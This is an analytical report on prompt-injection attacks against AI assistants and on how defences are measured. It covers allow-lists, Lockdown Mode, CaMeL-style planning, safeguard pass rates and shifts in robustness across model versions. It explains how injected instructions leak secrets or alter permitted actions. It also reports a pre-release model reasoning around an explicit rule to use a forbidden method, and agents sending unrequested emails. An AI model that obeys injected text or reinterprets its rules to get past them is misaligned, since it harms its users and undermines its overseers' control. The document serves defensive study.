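The other safeguard was an allow-list, which checks only where the data is going. It blocked every attack because the attacker's server wasn't on the list, and encoding the data differently couldn't have helped the attacker. That result follows from the rule itself, but it does show the advantage of a check that doesn't need to recognise the secret. An allow-list requires the developer to list every legitimate destination, which a company that emails new customers every day can't do.

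The two studies also tested different risks. The chatbot in the nine-configuration study took no actions, and the attacker typed to it directly. An output filter for secrets in a system prompt wouldn't stop an agent from deleting files or paying the wrong person. Rahman and Kim used indirect injection, but their agent made a single decision, and they didn't test whether it could leak a secret in pieces over several calls.

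### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT, is built mainly from rules of this kind. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*) and began offering it for personal accounts in June. When it is on, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages. No live request leaves OpenAI's network, so the model can't pass data to an attacker by putting it in a web address.

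According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, as of December 2026 the setting also turns off deep research and agent mode, stops ChatGPT from downloading files, and blocks network access for code written in the Canvas editor. ChatGPT may also not show images in ordinary answers. Users can still upload files, share conversations and use memory. The setting doesn't change network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

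Connected apps are the main gap in Lockdown Mode. On personal accounts, it stops apps from accessing outside services live or changing data in them where that would conflict with its protections. In managed workplaces, administrators choose which apps and actions remain available, because some work depends on them. OpenAI advises administrators not to enable actions whose effects an attacker might be able to see. It says that Lockdown Mode doesn't guarantee that data won't leak, and that an instruction hidden in an uploaded file can still cause a wrong answer.

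Willison approves of the design because no AI system decides what to block. An attacker can steal data only if an assistant has access to private data, reads untrusted text and has a way to send information out. He thinks the last of these is the easiest to restrict without making the assistant much less useful. He also points out that the setting's existence implies ChatGPT's defaults don't reliably stop a determined attacker. OpenAI replies that most users don't need the extra protection.

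### Planning before reading

Lockdown Mode removes capabilities for whole conversations. An application can keep more capabilities if it prevents outside text from influencing how it uses them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs based on this idea, each of which limits what an injected instruction can do.

| Design | How it works | What an injected instruction can still do |
|---|---|---|
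| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything from outside | Change what goes into a planned call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
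| Dual LLM | A planning model directs a reading model and handles its answers as placeholders that it can't open | Change the text behind a placeholder |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | Change values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the first action, if it is in the request |

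CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) combines the dual-LLM and code designs with a record of where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) describes CaMeL's parts in detail. Suppose the employee asks her assistant to find a supplier's address in her inbox and send the contract there, but an attacker has emailed her a false address for that supplier.

1. A planning model reads the employee's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the messages, extracts the address, finds the contract and sends it.
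2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and fetches the messages. The planning model never sees them.
3. The interpreter gives the messages to a second model, which has no tools, and asks it for an email address. The hostile message fools this model, and it returns the attacker's address.
4. The interpreter stores the address with a record that it came from an outside email. It stores the contract with a record of its source and of who may read it.
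5. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a function that examines the tool, the values and their records, and then allows or denies the call. The attacker isn't among the contract's permitted readers, so the policy denies it.

The fixed plan and the records stop different attacks. If the employee had asked only for a summary, the program would have contained no call to send anything, and an instruction to forward the contract would have had no effect. In this example the program does contain such a call, so the attacker only has to change the address, which the policy can prevent but the fixed plan can't.

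### What the design guarantees

Dongol states the guarantee precisely for small models of such systems. Complete secrecy would be the wrong standard, since an assistant that answers meeting requests has to reveal something about the user's calendar. Dongol instead compares the assistant with a reference version that has the same plan and the same rules, but whose model never obeys outside text. Take two runs, r₁ and r₂, that differ in their secrets, s₁ and s₂. They leak the difference between the secrets if

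Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂)

Act is what the attacker sends, and Obs is what the attacker sees. The assistant leaks a pair of secrets if the attacker sends the same message in both runs and can use the output to tell the secrets apart. The assistant is *relatively secure* if the reference version could also leak every pair of secrets that the assistant leaks.

Dongol proved that an assistant with separate planning and reading models, and a check that refuses to send private values, meets this standard however the reading model behaves. The proof depends on several assumptions:

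- Trusted code runs the plan exactly as written, and the planner has seen no outside text.
- Every tool call and every outside read goes through the check.
- The attacker can't write to the sources that the application trusts. A calendar that accepts invitations from strangers, for example, isn't a trusted source.
- The attacker can't see refused calls. An error message that shows the refused text can leak what the check was protecting.

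The plan can also leak a secret, for example by sending an outsider "yes" or "no" depending on the reading model's answer. The check allows both words because neither is private, but an injected instruction can make the choice between them reveal the secret. CaMeL has a stricter mode intended to prevent this, but Dongol has not yet analysed it.

The definition of relative security also has limits. It covers only leaks, so it doesn't rule out an attack that deletes the employee's mail. It also compares which secrets an attacker could tell apart, without measuring how much the attacker learns at once. If the normal task lets an outsider test one guess at a password, the application still counts as relatively secure when an injection reveals the whole password.

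The proof applies to Dongol's model, not the CaMeL software. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found gaps in the software's records. When a program chooses between two branches, CaMeL updates the records only on the branch that runs, although skipping the other branch can also reveal a secret. CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop that its records don't cover, and the retries can reveal a secret one bit at a time. Garby and colleagues built their own agent, Randori, on a small programming language and proved that its interpreter tracks these flows of information correctly.

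### The cost in usefulness

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL did much better than Spotlighting and tool filtering on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, with a modest drop in completed tasks. The paper predicts that this drop will shrink as models get better at planning. Rahman and Kim's simpler version, which only separated the planner from the reader, leaked nothing in 80 disguised attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and still summarised nine of ten clean pages correctly. SecAlign, the trained defence described earlier, leaked the token in 32.5% of attempts in the same set-up. But summarising a page is an easy case, because the plan doesn't depend on what the page contains.

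When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, turning on its policies reduced task completion much more. Completion fell from 67% to 37.5% with one model and from 71% to 37.5% with another. These figures are imprecise because there were only 16 tasks, each run three times.

The policies also had few attacks left to stop. Attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 runs without the policies and in none of 588 with them. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed a tool call that the task's plan would never contain, so the fixed plan was enough to block it. However, AgentDojo uses a fixed set of attacks. Someone targeting CaMeL specifically would aim at the values inside planned calls, where the policies matter most.

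Better planning may not remove this drawback. With TypeGuard, a system with similar rules, the number of completed tasks fell from 15 to 8 out of 21 on another part of AgentDojo. Its developers observed that many of the tasks need data to move in ways no secure policy would allow. The employee's request has the same problem. If the supplier's real address appears only in an outside email, a strict policy will block it along with the false one.

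TypeGuard's developers suggest asking the user in such cases, which brings back approval fatigue. Randori instead lets the planner declare, before it reads any outside data, that a sensitive call may use a particular outside value. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs across three models. Nikolaou and colleagues' system checks some policies before the plan runs, so the planner can repair a forbidden plan instead of failing halfway through.

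Running separate models also costs money. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) compared defences on 17 tasks for agents that operate a computer. CaMeL raised output from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000, at a total cost of $5.40. Extra checks against misleading screen content raised the cost to as much as $18.37.

The gains can disappear in other settings. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style gate and Progent, which restricts an agent's privileges, on agents that run shell commands. Neither measurably reduced attack success, and Progent cut the number of completed tasks by 64–75% on three of the four models with task-completion data. Of the defences added in that test, only a specially trained model helped. The gate lacked CaMeL's separate reading model, and the paper doesn't extend its conclusion to CaMeL itself. Shell commands may also be unusually hard to restrict. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues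 note that an assistant limited to finding and moving files can still copy sensitive ones to a public drive.

### Harm through permitted actions

An attacker may need only actions that the application permits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the assistant may send email, an injected instruction can put sensitive data in a plausible message. Checking the origin of each value, as CaMeL does, can stop the data from leaving, but it doesn't ensure that the message is true. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an employee who asks an assistant to email today's schedule to her boss. The plan has two legitimate steps, reading the calendar and emailing a known address, but an injected instruction in a calendar entry can still change what the email says.

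Both successful attacks on Randori were of this kind. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. With declarations switched off, the rules blocked the attack, but they would have blocked a genuine bill too. CaMeL's developers encountered the same case and excluded it from the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop. The rules can only take into account that the payment details came from a file, so a person or a model has to read the bill to judge whether it is genuine.

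## When an attack fails, was it the model or the safeguards?

A tester can tell roughly which protection stopped an attack by running the same test with and without the safeguards. Anthropic did this in the browser tests for Claude Opus 5, and four models that differed widely in resistance without safeguards scored almost the same with them.

### One browser test, with safeguards off and on

The test used 129 scenarios in which the attack always reached the model, either in the text of a page or in a screenshot. Anthropic kept the scenarios out of training, and a program in each one checked whether the attack had succeeded. Each model faced ten attempts per scenario, or 1,290 in total.

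Anthropic ran the models inside Claude Cowork and changed only the safeguards between runs, by switching on *auto mode*, its strongest set of safeguards for browser products. Auto mode consists of the two provider safeguards described earlier, the probes on tool results and the classifier on outgoing tool calls.

These are the results with extended thinking on:

| Model | Successful attempts, safeguards off | Scenarios with a success, safeguards off | Successful attempts, auto mode | Scenarios with a success, auto mode |
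|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 | 0.08% | 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 | 0% | 0 |

With the safeguards off, attempts succeeded about 34 times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Sonnet 5. With auto mode on, the number of successful attempts against the two models differed by one. Turning off extended thinking cut the success rate against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 17.8% without safeguards, but the rate with auto mode stayed at 0.08%.

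A result that depends on safeguards can easily be credited to the model alone. The headline of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* does this, although the article explains that Opus 5's score of zero holds only with auto mode on. Mythos 5 also scored zero with auto mode on, but failed in almost a third of attempts without it.

Cowork always runs the probes, even for customers who haven't chosen auto mode. Anthropic removed them only to measure the models, so the results with safeguards off don't describe a product that anyone can use.

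### Follow rate and pass rate

An attack that gets through everything has to succeed twice, which gives a simple formula:

breach rate = follow rate × pass rate

The follow rate is the chance that the model follows the planted instruction. The pass rate is the chance that the safeguards then let the attack through. For Opus 4.8, dividing the breach rate of 0.08% by the follow rate of 31.5% gives a pass rate of about 0.25%. About 406 attempts succeeded against the model alone, and one succeeded with auto mode on.

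Only about 48 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 on its own, so auto mode had far fewer attacks to stop. Even if auto mode had a 2% chance of letting each one through, eight times the rate estimated for Opus 4.8, the chance of seeing no breaches would be 0.98^48, or about 38%. The absence of breaches with Opus 5 is therefore weak evidence about the safeguards.

The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the pass rate for each model, shown in the last column below. This is the highest pass rate at which a test would still produce so few breaches at least 5% of the time. It assumes that attempts are independent and that the model alone would have failed equally often in both runs.

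| Model | Attempts that succeeded against the model alone | Breaches with auto mode | Highest plausible pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 406 | 1 | 1.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 383 | 0 | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48 | 0 | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12 | 0 | 22% |

The best evidence for auto mode comes from the two models that were least resistant to attack. No attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 with auto mode on, but safeguards that missed one attack in five could have produced the same result. Even these upper limits on the share of attacks missed are too low, because attempts within a scenario resemble one another. The 48 attacks that succeeded against Opus 5 without auto mode came from 11 scenarios. If each scenario counts as a single trial, the limit for Opus 5 rises from 6% to 24%.

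The breach rate is much better established. No breaches in 1,290 attempts puts it below about 0.2% for Opus 5 on these attacks, under the same assumption of independence. When the model or the safeguards change, it matters how much each contributed to that low rate, though a customer who never changes either may not care.

The safeguards' effect also becomes harder to measure as models improve. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test the company published. A model that follows fewer injected instructions leaves fewer for the safeguards to block, so testing them requires more attempts or a weaker model.

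### Where the formula is too simple

The formula is exact if a tester measures both rates in the same run, recording for each attempt whether the model followed the instruction and whether anything then blocked it. Anthropic's figures come from separate runs, which is a problem because the probes work before the model acts. A probe that flags a hostile page can therefore also change the follow rate.

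The 0.25% for Opus 4.8 therefore combines the effects of the probes and the classifier. The published results are consistent with the probes cutting the follow rate from 31.5% to 3.15% and the classifier letting through about 2.5% of what remained, but also with the probes having no effect and the classifier letting through 0.25%.

The pass rate also depends on which attacks reach the safeguards. An instruction subtle enough to fool Opus 5 may be harder to detect than most that fool Opus 4.8, so a pass rate estimated with one model may not hold for the other. The same problem applies to the two layers of auto mode, both of which Anthropic argues an attack has to defeat. If each layer missed 5% of attacks, the pair would miss 0.25% if the misses were unrelated, but 5% if both layers missed the same attacks.

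An attacker who prepares for the safeguards may find attacks that get past both the model and the safeguards. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic commissioned the test from an outside firm, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each and found no successful attacks. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a targeted attack, which succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of runs. He made too few runs to give a reliable rate, but they show that the firm's result doesn't hold for every kind of attack.

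*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports a few cases in which auto mode kept the agent from stopping harmful code. The formula assumes that a safeguard can only block attacks, so it can't represent these cases. If a safeguard sometimes interferes with a model that is doing the right thing, the breach rate can be higher than the model's own failures would suggest.

Finally, the formula applies to individual attempts and can mislead when applied to scenarios, because a scenario counts as lost after one success. If a model follows 10% of attempts in a scenario and the safeguards stop nine in ten of those, an attacker with 200 independent attempts still has an 87% chance of at least one breach. VentureBeat reports a test of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, in which attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt without safeguards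 and in 57.1% with them. The safeguards may have missed a much smaller share of successful attempts than the 73% obtained by dividing the second figure by the first. In the Opus 5 card's coding tests, probes cut successful attempts against Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%, but vulnerable scenarios only from 23 to 15 out of 40.

### Better safeguards around the same model

Another way to separate the causes is to compare two sets of safeguards on the same model. Jeffrey reports in *Claude for Chrome arrives despite 11% prompt injection success rate* that when Anthropic began piloting its Chrome extension in 2025, its safeguards lowered attack success from 23.6% to 11.2%. The safeguards therefore still let through almost half of the attacks that the model followed.

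Anthropic later compared old and improved safeguards on four models. An adaptive automated attacker had 100 attempts in each browser environment. The rates are per attack the model encountered, and the last two columns show the pass rates calculated from them.

| Model | Model only | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards | Old pass rate | Improved pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% | 78% | 14% |
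| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% | 78% | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 93% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 95% | 18% |

Suppose a customer moved from Sonnet 4 with the old safeguards to Opus 4.5 with the improved ones. Attack success would fall from 10.7% to 1.4%. The safeguards would account for most of that drop, though the customer might credit the new model. Changing only the safeguards would have cut the rate to 2.0%, compared with 7.6% from changing only the model.

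The old safeguards made only a small difference to Opus 4.5, which could be due to chance because each figure is based on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. The improvement from the new safeguards is far too large to be due to chance. These pass rates are still much higher than the 0.25% for auto mode, but the two tests used different attacks, so the gap doesn't measure how much the safeguards improved between them.

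### A small test with an enforced rule

Auto mode consists of detectors, so a tester has to estimate their pass rate. An enforced rule should have a pass rate of zero for whatever it forbids. In *Prompt Injection Evals*, Mikhalev (2026) tested such a rule with six small open models, each running an agent in a cluster with no route to the internet. The agent could send email, but its tool server accepted only addresses inside the company.

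This was a small test by one practitioner, using models much weaker than those behind commercial assistants. Each model attempted fifteen tasks three times. Twelve of these attempts involved hidden instructions in quarterly reports.

| Model | Hidden instructions acted on, of 12 | Attempts to email outside | Unrequested emails inside | Emails delivered outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 1B | 6 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
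| Qwen3.5 2B | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Granite 4.1 3B | 3 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| MiniCPM5 2B | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The most puzzling result came from Granite 4.0, which acted on half of the hidden instructions but never wrote an address outside the company. When a report contained an instruction to copy in an outside auditor, the model copied in an internal address instead. Judging from the emails alone, it seems to have had some tendency to avoid sending data to outsiders.

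The reason was that the software running the model read the mail tool's description, which permitted only company addresses, and prevented the model from writing anything else in the address field. Mikhalev then ran the test with this restriction hidden from the model. Granite 4.0 tried to email addresses outside the company 37 times, and the tool server refused every attempt.

Two enforced rules protected the company from Granite 4.0: one limited what the model could write, and the other limited what the server would accept. While the first rule was working, the second had nothing to block. Both were easy to mistake for cautious behavior by the model.

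Qwen3.5, by contrast, was the only model to ignore all twelve hidden instructions, but it tried to send mail outside 18 times because its users had asked it to. A tester counting refused emails would have ranked it the most easily hijacked. Its robustness is still uncertain, since a model that follows 22% of such instructions would have about a 5% chance of ignoring twelve in a row.

The design guaranteed the column of zeros for mail delivered outside, provided the software worked, because the network had no outside route and the server refused outside addresses. In the run shown in the table, four of the six models never tried to send anything outside, so their zeros don't test the server's rule. The 60 refused attempts are better evidence: 18 by Qwen3.5, 5 by MiniCPM5 and 37 by Granite 4.0 in the separate run.

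The rule also didn't cover email within the company. Granite 4.0 sent 17 emails to colleagues nobody had named, and three other models did the same less often. If those emails had contained salary records, the company would have had a serious incident, but the breach rate would still have been zero.

### Attacks that fail for other reasons

An attack can also fail when neither the model nor a safeguard resisted it. *INFUSE*, the benchmark for agents that run shell commands, reports its lowest attack success rate, 3.2% of runs, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the test limited the cost of each run, and many of this model's runs hit the limit and stopped early. *INFUSE* warns that the figure isn't a sign of robustness. An agent that stops early may never read the planted text, or may run out of budget before acting on it.

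The 3.2% is also only one of two scores for the same runs. It comes from a language model that read each record and judged whether the attack had influenced the agent. Automatic checks for concrete evidence, such as changed credentials, gave a rate of 11.4%. The judging model's rate was usually the higher of the two, averaging 19.6% across all 19 models, compared with 15.4% for the checks.

A tester who reads the agent's answers will also find very few that explain why an attack failed, because no model openly refused in more than 1.0% of attacked runs.

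Some agents aren't able to carry out an attack. DevConf.US (2026) lists a talk on a test of an agent that ran on a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 modified not to refuse. The testers gave the agent 91 hostile prompts, with aims such as stealing credentials and escaping from a restricted environment. With no isolation or other safeguards, the follow rate and the pass rate should both have been close to 100%.

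Attacks succeeded much less often than that. Red Hat (2026) reports success rates of 67% for two kinds of credential theft, 50% for escaping the restricted environment and 40% for gaining more control over the cluster. Each rate is based on few prompts. Still, a third or more of the attacks failed with a cooperative model and no safeguards, perhaps because the model made mistakes or lacked the necessary access. A more capable model might make fewer mistakes and carry out the same attacks successfully.

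The ordinary design of an application can also affect whether an attack succeeds. INFUSE repeated 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in a simple test agent, this time in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. These applications give the model structured tools, while the test agent had only a command line. The attacks succeeded again in 102 cases, or 22.4%. Some of the drop is probably chance, because INFUSE repeated only attacks that had worked the first time, and a lucky attack can fail on a second run even if nothing changes. The rest would come from differences between the test agent and the two applications, which may not have been intended as protection.

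### Hidden provider safeguards

A developer who tests a model through its supplier's public service can easily end up testing the supplier's safeguards too, without knowing it. The measured follow rate is then the model's own follow rate multiplied by the share of attacks the safeguards miss. For example, a result of 3% could come from a model that follows 3% of injected instructions with no filter, or from one that follows 30% behind a filter that stops nine in ten. In either case, the developer would probably record the 3% as model robustness.

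Alfasi (2026), in *Inside Claude Fable 5*, describes what looks like an example. His company, Reco, sells security software for AI agents. It ran 431 hostile tests on Claude Fable 5, with the attacks in user messages, tool results or the agent's memory. On a risk scale where lower is better, Fable 5 scored 0.044 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.036. The behaviour behind those scores was very different:

| | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
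|---|---|---|
| Empty responses | 61% | 1% |
| Responses with a tool call | 20% | 33% |
| Average length of response | 468 characters | 1,423 characters |

In one test, the attacker planted an instruction in a meeting transcript. Opus 4.8 pointed out the instruction and explained why it wouldn't comply, while Fable 5 returned nothing. Both received a perfect score. Alfasi attributes the empty responses to a safety filter on Anthropic's servers and describes the model behind the filter as eager to act.

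His explanation is plausible. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and Mythos 5 followed planted instructions in 29.7% of attempts in Anthropic's browser test. But Reco inferred the filter's role from the shape of the responses and couldn't switch it off to check. The filter was built to catch dangerous requests about hacking and biology, so it may have blocked many of the tests because they resembled hacking requests, without detecting that the instructions came from an attacker.

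Alfasi complains that a blocked attack looks the same as a dropped task because the server returns a success status and an empty answer. But he also reports that, according to Anthropic's documentation, such a response has "refusal" as its stop reason. A tester who records only the text of the answer would miss this.

Fallback, in which another model answers a blocked request, also makes it harder to tell whether the model or the safeguards failed. Anthropic includes fallback in its injection tests for Fable 5.1. For the newer Fable 5.2, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 answers blocked cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. If a planted instruction resembles a hacking request, the outcome may depend on Opus 4.8, which did worst in the browser test with its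 safeguards off.

The share of requests that take this route can also change between versions. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1. A developer comparing the two through the public service would therefore be comparing different mixtures of models as well as the two models themselves.

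## Do newer models always resist injection better?

Newer models usually resist prompt injection better than the ones they replace, but not always, and customers can't tell which upgrades are the exceptions from a model's release date, price or general ability. A fair comparison of two versions keeps the attacks, application, settings and safeguards the same. Few published comparisons keep all four the same.

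### The usual improvement

Anthropic came close in July 2026, when it tested Claude Opus 5 alongside Opus 4.8, the model it replaced, and two other recent models. Gray Swan's attack tool Shade had 200 attempts at each scenario. These are the results with thinking on and the safeguards off:

| Model | Coding, successful attempts | Coding, scenarios with a success (of 40) | Computer use, successful attempts | Computer use, scenarios with a success (of 14) |
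|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 | 7.14% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 | 0.54% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 | 2.25% | 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 | 0.82% | 4 |

From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the attack success rate per attempt fell by more than 90% in both tests. The number of vulnerable coding scenarios fell much less, and a persistent attacker could still succeed in a third of the coding scenarios tested.

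The coding result may overstate Opus 5's improvement. Shade had learned its coding attacks on earlier Claude models, and if those included Opus 4.8, the attacks were tailored to Opus 4.8 but not to Opus 5. But the improvement was about the same size in the computer-use test, where Anthropic doesn't describe using attacks learned on older models.

The trend seems to go back to at least Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports a 78.6% attack success rate after 200 attempts when that model operated a computer. That matches 11 out of 14, which suggests that this test also had 14 scenarios. If they were the same scenarios, attackers could break 11 with Opus 4.6, 7 with Opus 4.8 and 1 with Opus 5.

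OpenAI's models improved sharply between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores for two sets of known attacks, where a higher score means more resistance:

| Model | Attacks hidden in simulated email connectors | Attacks hidden in function calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 57.5% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 99.7% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 81.1% | 99.6% |
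| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97.8% | 99.6% |

Both sets came from data OpenAI used for training, so OpenAI warns that the scores don't show how the models would handle new attacks. GPT-5.2 may have become much more robust, or it may mostly have learned to resist the attacks in this data.

Measured gains between later generations also vary by test and by model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes an attack technique that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, also supplied attacks for GPT-5.6's training. On Gray Swan's benchmark, which OpenAI didn't write, the attackers' success rate within fifteen attempts barely changed, from 20.8% against GPT-5.5 to 20.0% against Sol. Over the same number of attempts, the rate for Claude fell from 5.5% with Opus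 4.8 to 2.0% with Opus 5.

### A stronger attacker

Gray Swan later built a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic published the results in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1. On the same 40 coding scenarios, with thinking on and no injection probes, 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, including at least one in every scenario.

Opus 4.8 has no separate result in this test, but one can be estimated from the Fable 5.1 run. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier sent about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks came from those requests. Successful attacks made up 56.87% of all attempts, so roughly 89% of the attempts that reached Opus 4.8 succeeded. Opus 5's result was about the same, although the older attacker had succeeded over twelve times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 5.

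The estimate is rough because the classifier picks out requests that resemble hacking, and these may have been the more effective attacks. Opus 5's result also includes requests that Opus 4.8 answered in its place, though Anthropic confirms that some attacks succeeded against Opus 5 itself. Anthropic treats the result as a stress test because the attacker had practised on the same scenarios. Still, a company that moved from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 because of the July figures couldn't have counted on the advantage lasting.

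No attacks succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, whereas some succeeded in those that its predecessor, Fable 5, answered itself. This is good evidence of progress between the two versions, although the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking.

### From GPT-4o to GPT-4.1

The clearest report of an upgrade making an application less resistant is an older one, Zang's *Your model upgrade just broke your agent's safety*. It describes a customer's agent whose resistance to prompt injection fell from 94% to 71% on the same tests after the agent moved from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. The failures came from instructions hidden in documents it retrieved.

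Zang attributes this to GPT-4.1 following instructions more closely and literally than GPT-4o. That is useful when the instructions come from the developer, but the newer model also followed instructions in the documents more literally. The customer fixed the problem with a classifier on the agent's output, stricter control of its tools and a system prompt rewritten for the new model.

Zang works for Promptfoo, which sells tools for testing AI applications and so benefits when customers worry about upgrades. He doesn't give the number of tests, describe the attacks or report a score after the repairs. His explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it, and the case doesn't show which of the three repairs mattered. This single case shows that an upgrade can lower resistance in one application, but not how often that happens.

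### Price, ability and other safety scores

In the July tests, Opus 5 resisted attacks better than Sonnet 5 in computer use but worse in coding, although Opus 5 is newer and belongs to a more expensive line of models. In computer use, attacks succeeded in 0.54% of attempts against Opus 5 and 2.25% against Sonnet 5. In coding, they succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 and 0.31% against Sonnet 5.

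The coding difference was small, with about 25 successful attacks against Sonnet 5 and 45 against Opus 5 out of 8,000 attempts each. It was much larger with the stronger attacker, which succeeded in 19.47% of attempts against Sonnet 5 and 90.93% against Opus 5. Sonnet 5 also did best in the browser tests. A company that switched its coding agent from Sonnet 5 to Opus 5 would have got a newer, more capable model that was easier to hijack.

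Mythos 5 also had mixed results at its release. According to Anthropic, it had the best result yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection, but on coding and computer-use safety tests it scored between two older models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

Other safety scores are no better at predicting resistance to injection. GPT-5.2 Instant gained over 40 points on email attacks, but its score for resisting jailbreaks fell from 97.6% to 87.8%. OpenAI attributed some of the drop to grading errors and the rest to a real regression in how the model handled certain requests for illicit help. That regression is separate from the model's resistance to instructions hidden in an email. Similarly, Mythos 5.1 was more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify, which an injected email might exploit. But Fable 5.1, which is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with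 stricter safeguards, did better than Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark.

### The effect of thinking

Many current models can think at length before they act, and customers often turn this off to save time and money. For Opus 4.8, thinking cut successful coding attacks from 17.44% of attempts to 7.03%. In the browser test, however, the attack success rate rose from 17.8% without thinking to 31.5% with it. Thinking made little difference in computer use, where 6.21% of attempts succeeded without it and 7.14% with it.

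The July figures for newer models need a correction. Gray Swan discovered that some of its runs labelled "without thinking" had in fact used thinking, because the default setting had changed for Claude 5 models. Anthropic gave corrected results in the Fable 5.1 card:

| Model and test | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 3.57% | 0.18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, computer use | 4.86% | 2.25% |
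| Claude Opus 5, coding, stronger attacker | 84.94% | 90.93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, coding, stronger attacker | 40.30% | 19.47% |

The mistake hid a large effect of turning thinking off. The July card listed Opus 5's computer-use rate "without thinking" as 0.39%, but the real figure was about nine times as high. A developer who read that card and turned thinking off would have badly underestimated the risk.

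The error didn't involve Opus 4.8, so the model's coding and computer-use figures stand. Its browser figures are less certain because the browser test ran inside Claude Cowork, and Anthropic later explained that users can't turn thinking off there. It is therefore unclear what the earlier runs without thinking measured.

Thinking probably helps because it gives a model time to notice that an instruction came from a web page or a file, but it can also lead the model to reason its way around a rule. Anthropic describes a near-final version of Opus 5 that was clearly told not to fetch web pages by a certain method. In its reasoning, the model mentioned the rule and worked towards a reading under which the rule didn't apply, then used the forbidden method. No attacker was involved, but a skilful injection could encourage the same kind of reasoning.

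An upgrade can change the default settings, which makes versions harder to compare. Suppose a company runs Opus 4.8 on coding tasks with thinking off, then moves to a model that has thinking on by default. Part of any improvement would come from thinking, and the company could have gotten that part by turning thinking on in Opus 4.8.

### Opposite rankings of GPT-5.6

Sol, Terra and Luna are three variants of GPT-5.6, with Sol the most capable. Two sets of tests, published within two weeks of each other, put them in opposite orders:

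| Model | OpenAI's indirect tests, average success rate | Gray Swan benchmark, success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |

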